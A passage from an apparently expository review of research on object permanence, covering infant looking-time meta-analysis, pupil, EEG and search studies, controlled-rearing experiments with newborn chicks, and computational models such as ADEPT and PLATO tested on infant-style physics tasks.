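Judging how reliable the effect is requires data from many experiments. In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. They compared looking times on three trials from each study: the last trial before the test, the first expected event and the first unexpected event. Infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at the unexpected event than at the expected one, and about 1.7 seconds longer at the expected event than on the last trial before the test. The second difference measures novelty alone, because the expected event was new to look at but violated no expectation.

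The effect of a violation was 0.29 and the effect of novelty was 0.24, relative to the spread of looking times. Both effects are small, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. In 62 of the 76 studies, infants looked longer at the unexpected event.

The studies had 25 infants each on average. If an infant's looking times for the two events correlate at about 0.5, a study of that size has only about a 30% chance of detecting an effect of 0.29, and an 80% chance would require about 95 infants. A single small study that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence against an expectation. Many positive results from small studies are also a reason to suspect that other studies went unpublished.

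Kunin and colleagues checked for bias in two ways. They found a shortage of imprecise studies with small or negative effects, but no excess of statistically significant results. When they corrected for possible bias, the effect of a violation fell to 0.17 by one method and 0.23 by the other, both reliably above zero.

Infants who habituated faster looked longer than other infants at the new but expected event, as one would predict, but their extra looking at the unexpected event was no greater. If infants looked at violations only because they were visually new, the same conditions should strengthen both effects. Kunin and colleagues consider this result their strongest evidence that the effects of novelty and violation are separate.

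It is good evidence against novelty as the whole explanation. It is much weaker evidence against a fixed preference for movement, because such a preference need not depend on habituation either. Only control conditions in each experiment can rule that preference out. The pooled studies are also mostly about the goals and actions of people and other agents, and the sample does not include the 1985 and 1987 screen experiments. Kunin and colleagues found no reliable difference between the physical and the psychological studies, but their average supports the method more than it supports any particular finding about objects.

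They suggest that computational models of the infant mind should represent the two kinds of novelty separately. A video model's surprise score combines them in one number. Matched pairs of videos remove much of the part of the score due to appearance, as a good control condition does in infant studies.

### Reaching in the dark

Measures other than looking time could settle some of this, because a liking for movement would not help an infant reach to the right place. But search tests can miss an expectation that an infant does have, since an infant can fail them through poor planning alone.

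Turning off the lights hides an object without putting anything in the way. In 1986, Bruce Hood and Peter Willatts reported that five-month-olds reached in the dark towards where they had seen an object. Rachel Clifton and colleagues published related work in 1993, and Shinskey reported in 2012 on how six-month-olds search in the light and the dark. Pätzold and Liszkowski say that six-month-olds also reach for things hidden in an opaque liquid.

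So some representation of an unseen object guides infants' hands two or three months before they lift a cloth to find a toy. But the infants reached with little or no delay, and less skilfully than adults do. These results cannot confirm the looking-time findings at two and a half or three and a half months, since infants that young have hardly begun to reach.

### Pupil size

Pupils widen with mental effort and surprise as well as in dim light, and infants cannot widen them on purpose. An experimenter can measure pupil size while different infants, or the same infant on different trials, look at the same picture. This removes most of the worry that infants' responses differ only because the test events look different.

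Sirois and Jackson measured pupil size as well as looking time in their version of the screen experiment. They found that pupils did not widen particularly at the impossible event. But they did not test older children, who surely have object permanence, so the method may not have been sensitive enough.

Pätzold and Liszkowski added that check. In their animations, a toy moved into an open door frame and either stopped there or continued out of sight. The door closed for two seconds, then opened. On some trials the frame was then empty, which was odd if the toy had stopped there and normal if it had left. Among 19 infants of 18 months, pupils shrank less at the empty frame when the toy should have been there (0.034 on the study's scale) than when it had left (0.054). Among 28 infants of ten months, they shrank by 0.039 in both cases.

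This result is evidence against object permanence in infants of three or four months, but it is less decisive than it looks. A direct comparison of the two ages gave a difference that chance would produce about 7% of the time, so the study does not firmly show that older infants respond more. The toys also moved by themselves. Luo, Kaufman and Baillargeon found that infants who have seen an object move by itself are less surprised when it is no longer behind a screen, provided it had somewhere else to go. The ten-month-olds may therefore have assumed that the toy drove off while the door was shut. Even the 18-month-olds showed no surprise when a toy that had left was back in the frame.

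Other pupil studies disagree with each other. Jackson and Sirois reported in 2009 that infants' pupils respond to surprising physical events. In *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025) tested 21 infants aged nine to ten months with violations of cohesion, solidity, number and expected action. The researchers did not find a clear pupil response across the four, but with so few infants they could easily have missed a small one.

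The measure works in adult dogs. Völter, Tomašić and colleagues (2023), in *Dogs' expectations about occlusion events*, showed 14 dogs an animated ball rolling behind a pole too thin to hide it. The dogs looked longer and their pupils dilated more when the ball did not come out than when it did. In another experiment, with real objects, dogs who had seen a ball disappear spent more time investigating it afterwards. All three measures agreed, unlike the measures in ten-month-old humans.

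### Looking to a parent

An infant puzzled by something may turn to an adult. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation of expectation*, used this behavior to distinguish surprise from interest in something new. They habituated 20 six-month-olds to a hand putting a toy hedgehog or snail behind a screen, which then dropped to reveal the toy. In the test, half the infants saw the hand put the other toy behind the screen, which dropped to reveal that toy. The rest saw the hand put the familiar toy behind the screen, but it dropped to reveal the other one.

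Both groups looked at the stage for longer than before, and social looks distinguished them where looking time did not. Infants who saw the toy switched turned to their parent 1.9 times on average, compared with 0.4 times on the last habituation trial. Infants who had only seen a new toy turned 1.1 times, which was not a reliable increase.

Dunn and Bremner conclude that social looks are a specific sign of a violated expectation, because both groups saw an equally new toy. But one group had already seen the new toy in the experimenter's hand, while the other first saw it when the screen dropped, which is when the researchers started counting looks. An infant with no expectation about what was behind the screen might still turn to a parent when a new toy suddenly appears. The experiment would be more convincing with a third group who saw a new toy revealed suddenly without first seeing another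 toy hidden.

Tedra Walden and colleagues found in 2007 that infants of six and nine months turned to their parents more often when the wrong number of Elmo puppets appeared. People can also change how infants react to an odd event in other ways. *Amazed or Amused*, a paper from 2026, combines the looking-time findings with findings that infants smiled and laughed when people did unusual but possible things.

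### What infants do with the object afterwards

In a 2015 study, Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed some 11-month-olds an object violating solidity, continuity or the need for support, and showed others a similar event with a normal outcome. They then let the infants handle the object and a new toy. Infants who had seen a violation explored the object more than the others did, and were more likely to learn something new that the experimenters taught them about it.

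How infants explored an object depended on what they had seen it do. After a ball seemed to pass through a wall, they tended to bang it on a surface. After it hung in mid-air, they tended to drop it. A preference for movement or novelty might make an object more attractive, but it does not explain why infants would test its hardness in one case and whether it would fall in the other. Infants also lose the extra interest once they have an explanation. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* (Liu, Lydic and colleagues, 2024) describes a later experiment in which infants did not explore the ball more if they saw that the wall had an archway it could have rolled through.

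This is the clearest evidence that infants detect what is wrong with an impossible event. But 11-month-olds have handled and dropped objects for months and could have learned all of this. Exploring an object also does not show that the violated expectation belongs to core knowledge, since 13-month-olds also explored more after someone drew an unlikely set of coloured balls from a container.

### Brain activity in infants and adults

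Electroencephalography, or EEG, records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Jordy Kaufman, Gergely Csibra and Mark Johnson used it in 2003 and 2005 to test whether six-month-olds keep representing an object after it goes out of sight. They measured gamma activity, a fast rhythm that other researchers had linked to holding an object in mind, and found the expected activity while the object was hidden.

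The object was out of sight for only about half a second in these recordings. Pätzold and Liszkowski suspect that the rhythm reflects a brief trace that helps infants see the object when it returns. Such a trace might be gone long before the end of the three seconds for which infants had to remember the box in the drawbridge experiment, or the two seconds for which the door stayed shut in their own experiment. The EEG results support some form of object permanence at six months, but over a much shorter interval than most of the looking-time studies require.

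Brain imaging can also directly test the objection that a violation holds attention because of how it looks. If so, the areas that first process the image should respond to it most. Liu and colleagues scanned 17 adults, and then another 32, as they watched videos based on infant experiments. Some videos showed objects passing through each other or vanishing. Others showed people or characters acting in ways that did not suit their goals.

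The early visual areas responded about equally to expected and unexpected events. Areas involved in deliberate attention responded more to unexpected events of both kinds. The left supramarginal gyrus, a brain region that is active when people predict how objects will move, responded more to physical violations in particular. Liu and colleagues found this pattern by exploring the first group's data after their planned whole-brain analysis had shown nothing consistent. They then registered the regions before testing the second group, which makes the result more believable.

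So adults respond to more than the patterns of light and movement in these videos. This does not show that infants do too, since adults have had decades to form expectations. But it shows that a brain can detect the violation in these displays separately from their appearance, and the same method could in principle be used with babies.

### Why infants look before they search

Infants look longer at some violations at two and a half months, reach for unseen objects in the dark at five or six months, and search under covers at about eight months. Their pupils may not respond to violations until even later. Anyone who takes longer looking as evidence of knowledge has to explain why the same knowledge appears so much later in other tasks.

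Poor planning explains part of the delay but probably not all of it. If infants left a covered toy alone because they could not work out how to get past the cover, they should have as much trouble with a transparent cover as with an opaque one. Shinskey and Munakata compared the two kinds of cover in 2001 and reported clear evidence against this explanation. The task seems to be hard because the toy is out of sight.

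Munakata's account of weak and strong memories fits that result, and it fits reaching in the dark if a visible cover competes with the memory of the toy in a way that darkness does not. It also fits a 2005 study by Ted Ruffman, Lance Slade and Jessica Redman, in which four-month-olds looked ahead to the correct one of two hiding places when an adult was about to fetch an object. They did so after a delay of two seconds but not after eight. The account fits the pupil results less well, because pupils widen without any planning by the infant and so should respond at least as readily as hands.

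Pätzold and Liszkowski suggest that young infants can represent a hidden object but do not do so automatically. They may need a reason, such as being about to grasp the object or having an adult draw attention to it. Familiarisation trials might provide a reason by preparing infants for the test, but the pupil experiment had no such trials. In 2019 the same researchers found an expectation about hidden objects at 12 months, though not at eight, when someone communicated with the infants about them. But Wang, Baillargeon and Brueckner tested much younger infants, also without familiarisation. Those infants watched real objects on a stage, whereas the pupil study used animations, and nobody seems to have tested whether that explains the different results.

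The fairest comparison would use the same hidden toy for both measures. Dunn and Bremner describe two studies that came close, both using the A-not-B task. In Michael Hofstadter and Steven Reznick's study, infants who reached for the toy made the usual errors, while those who watched an experimenter retrieve it looked to the right place. Martha Ann Bell and Stephanie Adams found no such difference. In both studies, experimenters moved the toy back and forth between the hiding places several times, which makes the task harder than Piaget's. Bell and Adams's infants were right on only about 55% of the trials in which the toy had not moved, compared with the usual 80% to 90%, so they may have been too confused to do well on either measure.

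## Chicks raised in controlled visual worlds

Studies of human infants can't separate early learning from unlearned expectation, because it would be unethical to raise a baby who never sees people walk behind furniture or spoons disappear into bowls. Newborns have seen far less than older infants, but they see poorly and can't search for objects.

Newly hatched chicks avoid both problems. They can walk on their first day and don't need a parent, so an experimenter can hatch them in the dark and control everything they see afterwards. Samantha Wood and Justin Wood point out in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* that this is not possible with primates, rodents or pigeons, whose young need a caregiver. Chicks also imprint: they become attached to an object they see soon after hatching, normally their mother, and try to stay near it. When that object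 goes out of sight, a chick has a reason to search for it.

In 1998, Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues reported that five-day-old chicks could find an object they had imprinted on after it went behind one of two screens. But the researchers had first trained the chicks to search behind a screen, which gave the birds some opportunity to learn about hiding.

### Searching without having seen anything hidden

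Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2024) removed that opportunity in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*. They wore night-vision goggles to carry each chick from a dark incubator to its own white plastic chamber, 66 centimetres long and 42 wide, with monitors on two opposite walls. The chamber held no solid objects. They fed the chicks loose grain because a heap of grain doesn't hold together as an object does.

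For four days, eight chicks saw a red three-lobed object moving around an otherwise empty virtual room. Nothing ever passed in front of it. Over the next six days, a chick could start a test trial by walking up to the object. Two screens then rose from the virtual floor on either side of the object. In some trials, the object moved behind one of the screens. In others, one screen slid across to cover the object and then slid back, carrying the object with it. The object stayed out of sight for two minutes while a camera recorded which screen the chick stood near.

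The sliding screen makes the task harder, because the chick last saw the object in the middle of the room. According to Piaget, children can't account for such unseen movements until their second year. The chicks, which were five to ten days old, spent more time near the correct screen in both kinds of trial. Their preference was strong in the first minute and weak in the second.

These chicks can't have learned about hidden objects by watching one thing hide another, but they did have some related experience. Whenever a chick turned away, the object left its view, and it was usually still there when the chick turned back. A network like Munakata's might learn from this to retain information about objects that are out of view. The object also switched monitors every two hours, so the chicks had seen it leave one place and appear in another without moving through the space between.

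### A world where hidden objects change places

In the second experiment, Wood and colleagues raised some chicks in a world that contradicted object permanence. For four days, the chicks watched an object move behind one of two screens. After a delay of up to 20 seconds, both screens sank into the floor. The object was always behind the screen it had moved behind for the four chicks in the natural world, and always behind the other screen for the four in the unnatural world. Each chick saw thousands of these events, and the outcome was equally predictable in both worlds.

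The screens never came down during the test, so the chicks got no further evidence about where the object was. A chick that had learned the unnatural world's rule should have gone to the opposite screen. All four chicks from the unnatural world went to the screen where they had seen the object disappear, as did the four from the natural world.

The effect sizes in the table are the chicks' average preference for the screen the object should be behind, divided by how much the chicks differed from one another. The last column counts the chicks that individually showed a reliable preference in the first minute.

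| Condition | Chicks | Effect over two minutes | Effect in first minute | Chicks with the preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object moves behind a screen | 8 | 2.31 | 2.93 | 8 |
| Screen carries the object away | 8 | 1.45 | 1.37 | 7 |
| Raised in the natural world | 4 | 2.29 | 5.59 | 4 |
| Raised in the unnatural world | 4 | 2.00 | 2.48 | 4 |

These effects are far larger than Kunin and colleagues' average of 0.29 for a violation in infant research, but the figures are not comparable. Each chick completed an average of 1,351 trials in the first experiment and 1,661 in the second, and averaging over so many trials removes most of the noise from an animal's score. Infants usually give only a few looking times each.

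The many trials leave little doubt about how these particular chicks behaved, but they are weaker evidence about chicks in general. If only half of all chicks raised in the unnatural world went to the natural screen, all four chicks in a sample would still do so one time in 16. The evidence comparing the two worlds is weaker still. Wood and colleagues describe the groups' behaviour as nearly identical, but with four chicks in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate weakening of the expectation.

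It is also possible that the unnatural-world chicks learned where the object would reappear but did not act on it. Both screens were on the same monitor, so a chick that chose wrongly was only a few steps from the right place and had little to gain by changing its habits. Recording where chicks look just before the screens drop would better test what they predict.

The chicks could also have chosen correctly in both experiments by following a simpler rule, which is to go to the side where something last moved. In the first experiment, either the object or a screen moved to the correct side, and nothing moved to the other. Wood and colleagues could test whether chicks follow this rule by hiding the object behind one screen and then moving the other screen.

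Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested a more sophisticated mechanism in a 2024 blog post, *Woods' new preprint on object permanence*. Birds and mammals have a midbrain structure that turns the eyes and head towards things worth investigating. Byrnes proposes that it also estimates where something worth approaching is likely to be, and shifts the estimate with any movement at that spot. If a screen hiding the object slid away, the estimate would move with it. This circuit would not learn, so thousands of contrary examples would not change it. Byrnes presents this as a hunch, but it is close to Spelke's view that core knowledge depends on old structures below the cortex.

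### Objects that jump in full view

The chicks' expectation does depend on some kinds of experience. In *Using automated controlled rearing to explore the origins of object permanence*, Prasad, Wood and Wood (2019) had already used automated chambers to study how chicks come to search for hidden objects. Wood and colleagues report that chicks in that study searched correctly after imprinting on a virtual object, but that chicks raised with objects whose visible movement was discontinuous developed impaired object permanence. Jumps that happened out of sight, by contrast, had no measurable effect.

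This fits poorly with a simple version of core knowledge, in which experience should make little difference to the basic principles. One explanation is that chicks learn continuity from what they see in their first days and then extend it to what they can't see. Chicks that learn this way would pass the first experiment without ever having seen an object hidden. This explanation accounts less easily for why the chicks in the unnatural world ignored thousands of counterexamples, unless chicks learn only from movement they can follow.

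Another explanation is that jumpy movement prevents chicks from forming a good representation of the object. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, cite experiments in which chicks raised with such movement failed even simple tests of colour and shape recognition. A chick that can't recognise its object may have no reason to wait beside the screen that hides it. In that case, its failure to search would not show that it lacked object permanence.

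### Waves in the retina before hatching

If chicks expect objects to persist the first time they see one, some process before hatching must have produced the expectation. Wood and colleagues suggest that this process may be a kind of training on waves of spontaneous retinal activity, which Spelke mentioned in fetal mice and which also occur in birds. Like an object, each wave is a connected patch that holds together and moves along an unbroken path.

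The brain could learn from these waves through spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which the connection from one neuron to another gets stronger when the first tends to fire just before the second. A wave makes neighbouring cells fire in succession, so it would strengthen connections that suit smooth, continuous movement. If this learning happened during a critical period, after which such connections are hard to change, it could also explain why the unnatural world had so little effect.

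The proposal explains cohesion and continuity better than it explains object permanence. A wave starts, spreads and dies out. It doesn't pass behind another wave and reappear on the far side, so a brain couldn't learn about hidden things directly from waves. A brain trained on waves would still need some way to keep track of a pattern when its input stops.

Researchers have begun to test what networks can learn from such waves. In *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry* (2023), Andrew Ligeralde and colleagues trained networks on recordings of active retinas. The training made the networks considerably better at recognising things that had shifted position, but only slightly better at classifying images in general.

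In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained transformers on up to 160,000 images of simulated waves, with settings based on chicks. Transformers are networks with no built-in assumption that neighbouring parts of an image belong together. The training rule made them represent images similarly if they occurred within 300 milliseconds of each other, and differently if they were further apart.

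After training, the early layers were sensitive to the angles of edges and the later ones to shape, and each successive layer drew on a larger area of the image. Newborn animals' visual systems have the same three features. None of these features appeared in untrained networks, or in networks that received the same images in scrambled order, so the trained networks must have relied on the smooth movement of the waves.

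Pandey and colleagues conclude that there is no need to give genes a central role in organising the visual system. This goes beyond their evidence, which shows that waves and a general learning rule can produce this organisation, but not that they do so in a chick. Genes also help build the retina that makes the waves, and the simulation copied the properties of those waves. None of the three measures concerns hidden objects, so the results don't test object permanence.

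If the wave proposal is right, object permanence would still count as "innate" by Spelke's definition, but a chick would have acquired it the way a network learns, by adjusting connections to fit a stream of activity. The abstract *Flexible Brains + Structured Bodies* applies this idea to object perception in general. It argues that the body, including the retina, produces structured experience both before and after birth, and that a flexible brain becomes specialised by adapting to it. This view is closer to architectural than to content nativism, although evolution could still have shaped the waves so that an animal learns about objects from them.

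### Networks trained on a chick's surroundings

The chambers let researchers give a network roughly the same visual surroundings as an animal. So far, researchers have mostly used them to study how chicks recognise an object from new angles. In 2013, Justin Wood raised 35 chicks for a week with a single object that rocked back and forth through 60 degrees. He then let them choose between that object and an unfamiliar one. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021) reports that the chicks scored 79% when they saw their object from the familiar side and 69% when they saw it from new angles, where guessing would give 50%. Wood concluded that newborn brains come with machinery for recognising objects.

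Lee and colleagues rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual camera around in it and trained convolutional networks on the images. These networks detect local patterns across the whole image, which gives them a useful bias before training. A network trained on 10,000 views of a single object could do about as well as the chicks. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, found that transformers, which lack this bias, could also match the chicks.

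In 2024, Pandey, Lee and colleagues separated what a network learned from what its design supplied. A small convolutional network with four layers scored 52.5% before training and 77.2% afterwards, so nearly all of its ability came from the images. But a network with 34 layers scored 76.1% without training. Most of the models that learned from the order of the images also did well and badly on the same angles as the chicks. Pandey and colleagues, including Wood, now say his 2013 conclusion needs revising, because a general ability to learn from changes over time is enough to explain the result.

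The networks show that the chicks' surroundings contained enough information to learn the task, but not that the chicks learned it this way. Even if the chicks already had the ability, a network could still acquire it from the same views.

### What equal input does not equalise

The chicks and the networks saw different images of the same chamber. For the networks, a script moved a virtual camera around the chamber and kept it pointed at the object between head turns. The chicks chose where to go and what to look at, and could see their own wings and feet. They also had any benefit that retinal waves provide, whereas the networks started from random settings.

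The amount of experience is also hard to match. Pandey and colleagues estimate that 80,000 training images amount to about four hours of a chick's life, if the brain learns from ten images a second and the chick sleeps half the time. On the same assumptions, a chick takes in about three million images in its first week. The networks had fewer different images, but they went through them 100 times, for a total of eight million presentations.

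The tests also differed. The researchers usually tested a network by training a simple readout on labelled images of both objects, often from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles. The chicks got no labels and had seen only one object before the test. The trained readout explains how an otherwise untrained network could score 76%. Pandey and colleagues also tried a fairer test without labels, which measured how well a network could reconstruct each object after training on only one. The convolutional network and three of the four transformers reconstructed the familiar object better than the unfamiliar one.

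In another comparison, networks trained on video from adults' head-mounted cameras did about as well on the recognition test as those trained in the virtual chamber. The adults were going about their daily lives and not looking at the test objects, so general visual features seem to be enough to pass. This suggests that passing is little evidence of learning from experience with a particular object.

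The gap between chicks and machines was larger when the networks were given bodies. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, put 312 artificial agents in the virtual chamber and let them move around. In Wood's experiment, all the chicks imprinted and 87% recognised their object from new angles. Only 37% of the agents imprinted, and only 5% recognised their object from new angles. This may be partly because the agents' learning rule rewarded them for finding new sights, whereas an imprinted chick seeks out a familiar one.

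None of these studies tested whether a network expects a hidden object to persist, and most of the networks could not have passed such a test because they process one image at a time. Once an object has gone behind one of two identical screens, the image is the same whichever screen hides it, so the network's representation must be too. To repeat the chick experiments, researchers would need a network that keeps information from earlier images. They could train it on video of a single object moving in the otherwise empty room, then show it the two screens for the first time.

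## Computer models that are given objects to start with

Most of the networks in the chick studies could not have kept track of a hidden object, because they processed one image at a time. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers gave versions of the infant tests to models that carry information from one frame to the next. Some were object-centric models, which are built to represent a scene as a set of separate objects. Comparing them with other networks helps show whether a model needs to divide a scene into objects to produce infant-like surprise, and whether doing so is enough.

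### ADEPT, which has objects and physics built in

*Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2019) describes ADEPT, a working model of the idea that infants might have something like a game engine in their heads. Spelke, Tenenbaum and Ullman, who had suggested the idea, helped build the model.

ADEPT first uses one network to outline the objects in each frame and another to estimate each object's position, size and motion. The second network sorts shapes into only two kinds, ellipsoids and large thin slabs, which are usually screens. A toy rabbit, for example, becomes an ellipsoid. Smith and colleagues made the shapes this coarse so that the model could handle new objects, and because young infants also seem to track objects without using much detail about their shape.

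A ready-made physics engine then simulates how the objects will move next, with some random variation. ADEPT runs many versions of the scene in parallel, each with slightly different positions and speeds for the objects. It compares each new frame with what each version predicted, then gives more weight to the versions that fit, copies them, and drops the ones that fit poorly. Computer scientists call this method a particle filter.

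An ordinary physics engine never lets an object vanish, so after an impossible event every version would be wrong and the model could not recover. Smith and colleagues therefore let objects appear, disappear or change speed for no reason, but only very rarely.

ADEPT's surprise at any moment depends on how probable its versions made the new observation:

surprise = −log(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …)

Here w is the weight of a version, and p is the probability, under that version, of what the model now observes. A video's score is the surprise at its most surprising moment.

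Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and the screen then drops. While the ball is hidden, the picture fits versions with and without a ball behind the screen equally well, so the versions with a ball keep their weight. To use invented numbers, say they hold 99% of the weight when the screen drops, versions in which the ball has vanished hold 1%, and each version gives a probability of 0.9 to the outcome it predicts and 0.001 to the other. If the ball is there, the total probability is about 0.89 and the surprise is 0.12. If the floor is empty, the total is about 0.01 and the surprise is 4.6. The versions without a ball then hold about 90% of the weight, so the next frame of empty floor produces a surprise of only 0.2.

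ADEPT's physics engine keeps a hidden ball in existence by default, so ADEPT has object permanence before it has seen any video.

### How ADEPT did on eight infant tests

Smith and colleagues trained ADEPT's perception on 1,000 videos of objects moving without colliding. They then tested the model on 1,512 videos in eight scenarios, most of them based on infant experiments, using objects that had not appeared in training.

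For comparison, they trained three networks that did not represent objects separately. Two of them, an encoder-decoder network and a GAN, predicted the layout of a frame from two earlier ones. A GAN is trained to produce output that a second network cannot distinguish from real data. The third network, an LSTM, kept a running memory. The table gives paired accuracy in per cent.

| Scenario | Impossible event | ADEPT | Encoder-decoder | GAN | LSTM |
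|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create | An object appears behind a screen that hid nothing | 77 | 51 | 63 | 47 |
| Vanish | An object disappears behind a screen | 83 | 52 | 50 | 50 |
| Overturn (short) | A screen swings through a hidden object | 79 | 61 | 81 | 52 |
| Overturn (long) | The screen also swings back and reveals the object | 73 | 53 | 84 | 63 |
| Discontinuous (invisible) | One object gets from screen to screen without crossing the gap | 79 | 77 | 76 | 34 |
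| Discontinuous (visible) | An object crosses the gap, but two objects turn up at the end | 80 | 82 | 60 | 53 |
| Delay | An object passes behind a screen much too fast | 76 | 29 | 60 | 40 |
| Block | An object ends up on the far side of a wall | 68 | 52 | 44 | 44 |

Only ADEPT was reliably above chance in all eight scenarios. But the GAN, which does not represent objects, scored higher than ADEPT on both versions of Baillargeon's drawbridge test. In the control videos the screen stops when it reaches the object, so the impossible video also contains more movement. A network would therefore pass if its errors just increased with the amount of movement. Critics of the infant drawbridge experiment made much the same objection, and Baillargeon answered it with a condition in which there was no box. The networks' drawbridge scores need a similar control before they count as evidence about hidden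 objects.

In the delay scenario, ADEPT detected that an object had reappeared too soon, but the four-month-olds whom Spelke and colleagues tested in 1995 showed no clear sign of finding this unexpected. ADEPT's physics engine gets speeds right, which may make the model less like a young infant in this case.

Smith and colleagues also compared ADEPT with 60 adults, who rated how surprising they found a selection of 64 videos. ADEPT distinguished the impossible videos from the possible ones about as well as the adults in six of the eight scenarios, but did clearly worse on "create" and "block". None of the three networks beat chance in more than half of the scenarios. Because the comparison was with adults, it provides little evidence about whether ADEPT has difficulty with the same events as infants.

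ADEPT had trouble with "block" partly because of how it compares its versions with the picture. In one failure, the versions had the object to the left of the wall while the video showed it just to the right. The two places were close together, so ADEPT treated the difference as a small measurement error. Its physics engine does not let objects pass through walls, but the part that matches objects to the picture ignored the wall between the two places.

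ADEPT also scored 73% on the object-permanence part of IntPhys, after Smith and colleagues retrained its perception on that test's more realistic textures, while the best of the other three networks scored 65%. So representing separate objects and simulating them with a physics engine is enough to produce much infant-like surprise. ADEPT cannot show whether a model could learn the physics, because its physics engine is built in.

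### A network trained on scenes like the tests

In *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology* (2018), Luis Piloto and colleagues had already tried the infant method on a network that learns everything from video. Their network had a memory, but nothing in its design divided a scene into objects. It formed an expectation before each frame and revised it afterwards. They measured surprise by the size of the revision because earlier research had found that this predicts where and how long people look.

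The tests covered five concepts, including continuity, solidity and the idea that an object inside a container moves with it. For each concept, Piloto and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of ordinary training scenes and controls. The controls kept the network's prediction error from rising merely because an ending was unfamiliar. In the object permanence training, for example, a plank sometimes fell flat beside a cube, so flat planks and cubes had already appeared together. In the impossible test video, the plank fell on the cube and still ended up flat.

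With a separate network trained for each concept, the impossible videos produced more surprise on average for all five concepts. A single network trained on everything succeeded on all but containment. The networks' predictions also looked sensible. After the plank came down on a magenta cube, the predicted frames showed the plank propped up with some magenta showing above it, while the actual video showed the plank lying flat.

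Some cognitive scientists, including Tenenbaum and Ullman, wrote in 2017 that genuine intuitive physics was unlikely to emerge in a fairly generic network. The 2018 result counts against a strong version of that claim. But Smith and colleagues objected that the training scenes were too close to the tests. Infants get far less practice with the apparatus used to test them. A network trained on thousands of scenes of planks falling on cubes may learn a lot about planks and cubes without expecting objects in general to persist.

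### PLATO and the Physical Concepts dataset

Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later built PLATO, a model that does divide scenes into objects, and trained it on more varied scenes (*Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, 2022). Unlike ADEPT, PLATO has no physics engine.

PLATO's first part, an object encoder, receives each frame with masks that mark exactly which pixels belong to each object. It turns the visible part of each object into a list of 16 numbers. The encoder learns by rebuilding each object's image from its list, and Piloto and colleagues then keep its settings fixed.

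The second part, the dynamics predictor, learns to predict each object's list in the next frame. For object k it works roughly like this:

predicted zₖ(t+1) = F(all of object k's lists so far, object k's memory, the influence of the other objects)

F is the same for every object, so whatever the predictor learns from a ball rolling past a ramp also applies to a ball rolling on its own.

The 300,000 training videos each lasted two seconds and showed simple blocks and balls rolling, colliding, falling into containers and going behind a curtain. None showed the exact events in the tests. The training and test videos together make up the Physical Concepts dataset.

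To build the tests, Piloto and colleagues filmed two possible events that share one frame, usually a moment when something blocks the view. They then cut both videos at that frame and joined the start of each to the end of the other, which made two impossible videos. Together, the impossible videos contain exactly the same frames as the possible ones, and the same pairs of neighbouring frames. A model can therefore find something wrong only by connecting what it sees now with what it saw several frames ago. This test is stricter than most infant experiments, where the possible and impossible events look different.

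A test counts as correct if the two impossible videos together produce more error than the two possible ones. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) describes a problem with such tests, which is that adding up the error over a whole video can hide where it came from. But Piloto and colleagues also plotted PLATO's error frame by frame, and the gap between impossible and possible videos appeared at about the time the impossible event began.

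They compared PLATO with two "flat" models that described the whole scene in a single list. One used a list of 128 numbers, the same total as PLATO uses for its eight objects, and the other had a predictor with as many adjustable settings as PLATO's. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over five training runs.

| Concept | An impossible event | PLATO | Flat, same list length | Flat, same number of settings |
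|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | A ball passes behind two pillars but not through the gap | 89 | 71 | 55 |
| Directional inertia | A ball hits a block at an angle and rolls back the way it came | 73 | 69 | 45 |
| Solidity | A tall block sinks out of sight in a shallow container | 72 | 50 | 37 |
| Object persistence | A plank falls on a cube and ends up flat | 68 | 51 | 50 |
| Unchangeableness | Objects swap colours, shapes or places behind a curtain | 66 | 49 | 54 |

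PLATO was reliably above chance on all five tests. The better flat model was reliably above chance only on continuity, and its results varied widely from one training run to the next. PLATO led that model by only about three points on the inertia test, where nothing is hidden, and by between 16 and 22 points on the other four. Being given separate objects seems to have helped most when the model had to retain information about something out of sight.

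### The hidden ball in PLATO

ADEPT keeps a running estimate of a hidden ball's position that can be read off, but PLATO does not. PLATO's encoder describes only what is visible, so while the ball is behind the screen, its list is the one for an empty image, and the correct prediction for the next frame is empty too. PLATO still has a place reserved for the ball, a record of the ball's earlier lists, and a memory that carries over from frame to frame.

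When the screen moves away, the predictor should use that record to predict a ball again. PLATO turns the prediction into an image, and if the real frame shows bare floor, the difference counts as surprise. The expectation therefore depends on how the predictor has learned to use the record. Before training, PLATO had the same masks and reserved places but averaged 50.4% across the five concepts.

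In *X-VoE*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether PLATO represents an object hidden behind a screen. They removed the screen from PLATO's representation and turned the rest back into a picture, but the hidden object was missing. PLATO can predict that a ball will reappear without representing it, while it is hidden, in a form that its decoder can turn into a picture.

The record of earlier lists was not enough on its own. When Piloto and colleagues removed the frame-to-frame memory but kept the record, PLATO did poorly on object persistence and unchangeableness, the tests in which objects were hidden longest.

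### New objects, and how much video PLATO needed

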